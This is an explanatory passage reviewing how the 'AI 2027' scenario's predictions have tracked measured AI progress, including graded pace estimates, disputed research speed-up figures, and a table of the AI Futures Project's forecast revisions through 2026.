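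*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, checked its dated predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and the August review gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 65%, the scenario's events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

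This average combines measures with very different results. A critic in a discussion on Second Thoughts pointed out that, on the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept the average up, and revenue was at 80% of the prediction. In the scenario, agents could also by now do tasks that take people months, measured on a METR-style scale. That is several times Todd's estimate and, by Naam's reckoning, more than 100 times what agents manage on real research work.

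After METR's report, the same forecasters put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. The two gradings can't both be a good guide to the pace. The earlier 17% figure rested on guesses about uplift and the later figure on one company's redacted data, so nobody outside the companies knows whether this part of the scenario is early or late.

The forecasters' own dates have moved about as much as the evidence:

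| When | Change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the *AI 2027* model had |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change, with dates slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 |

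The first change comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the second from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and few others publish their revisions so openly. But a median that moves three years in three months is very uncertain, and the next report from inside an AI company could move it again in either direction.

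Forecasters who expected slower progress have also been wrong. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and this happened within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes the risks of fast progress seriously, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team had also not expected much acceleration before it investigated.
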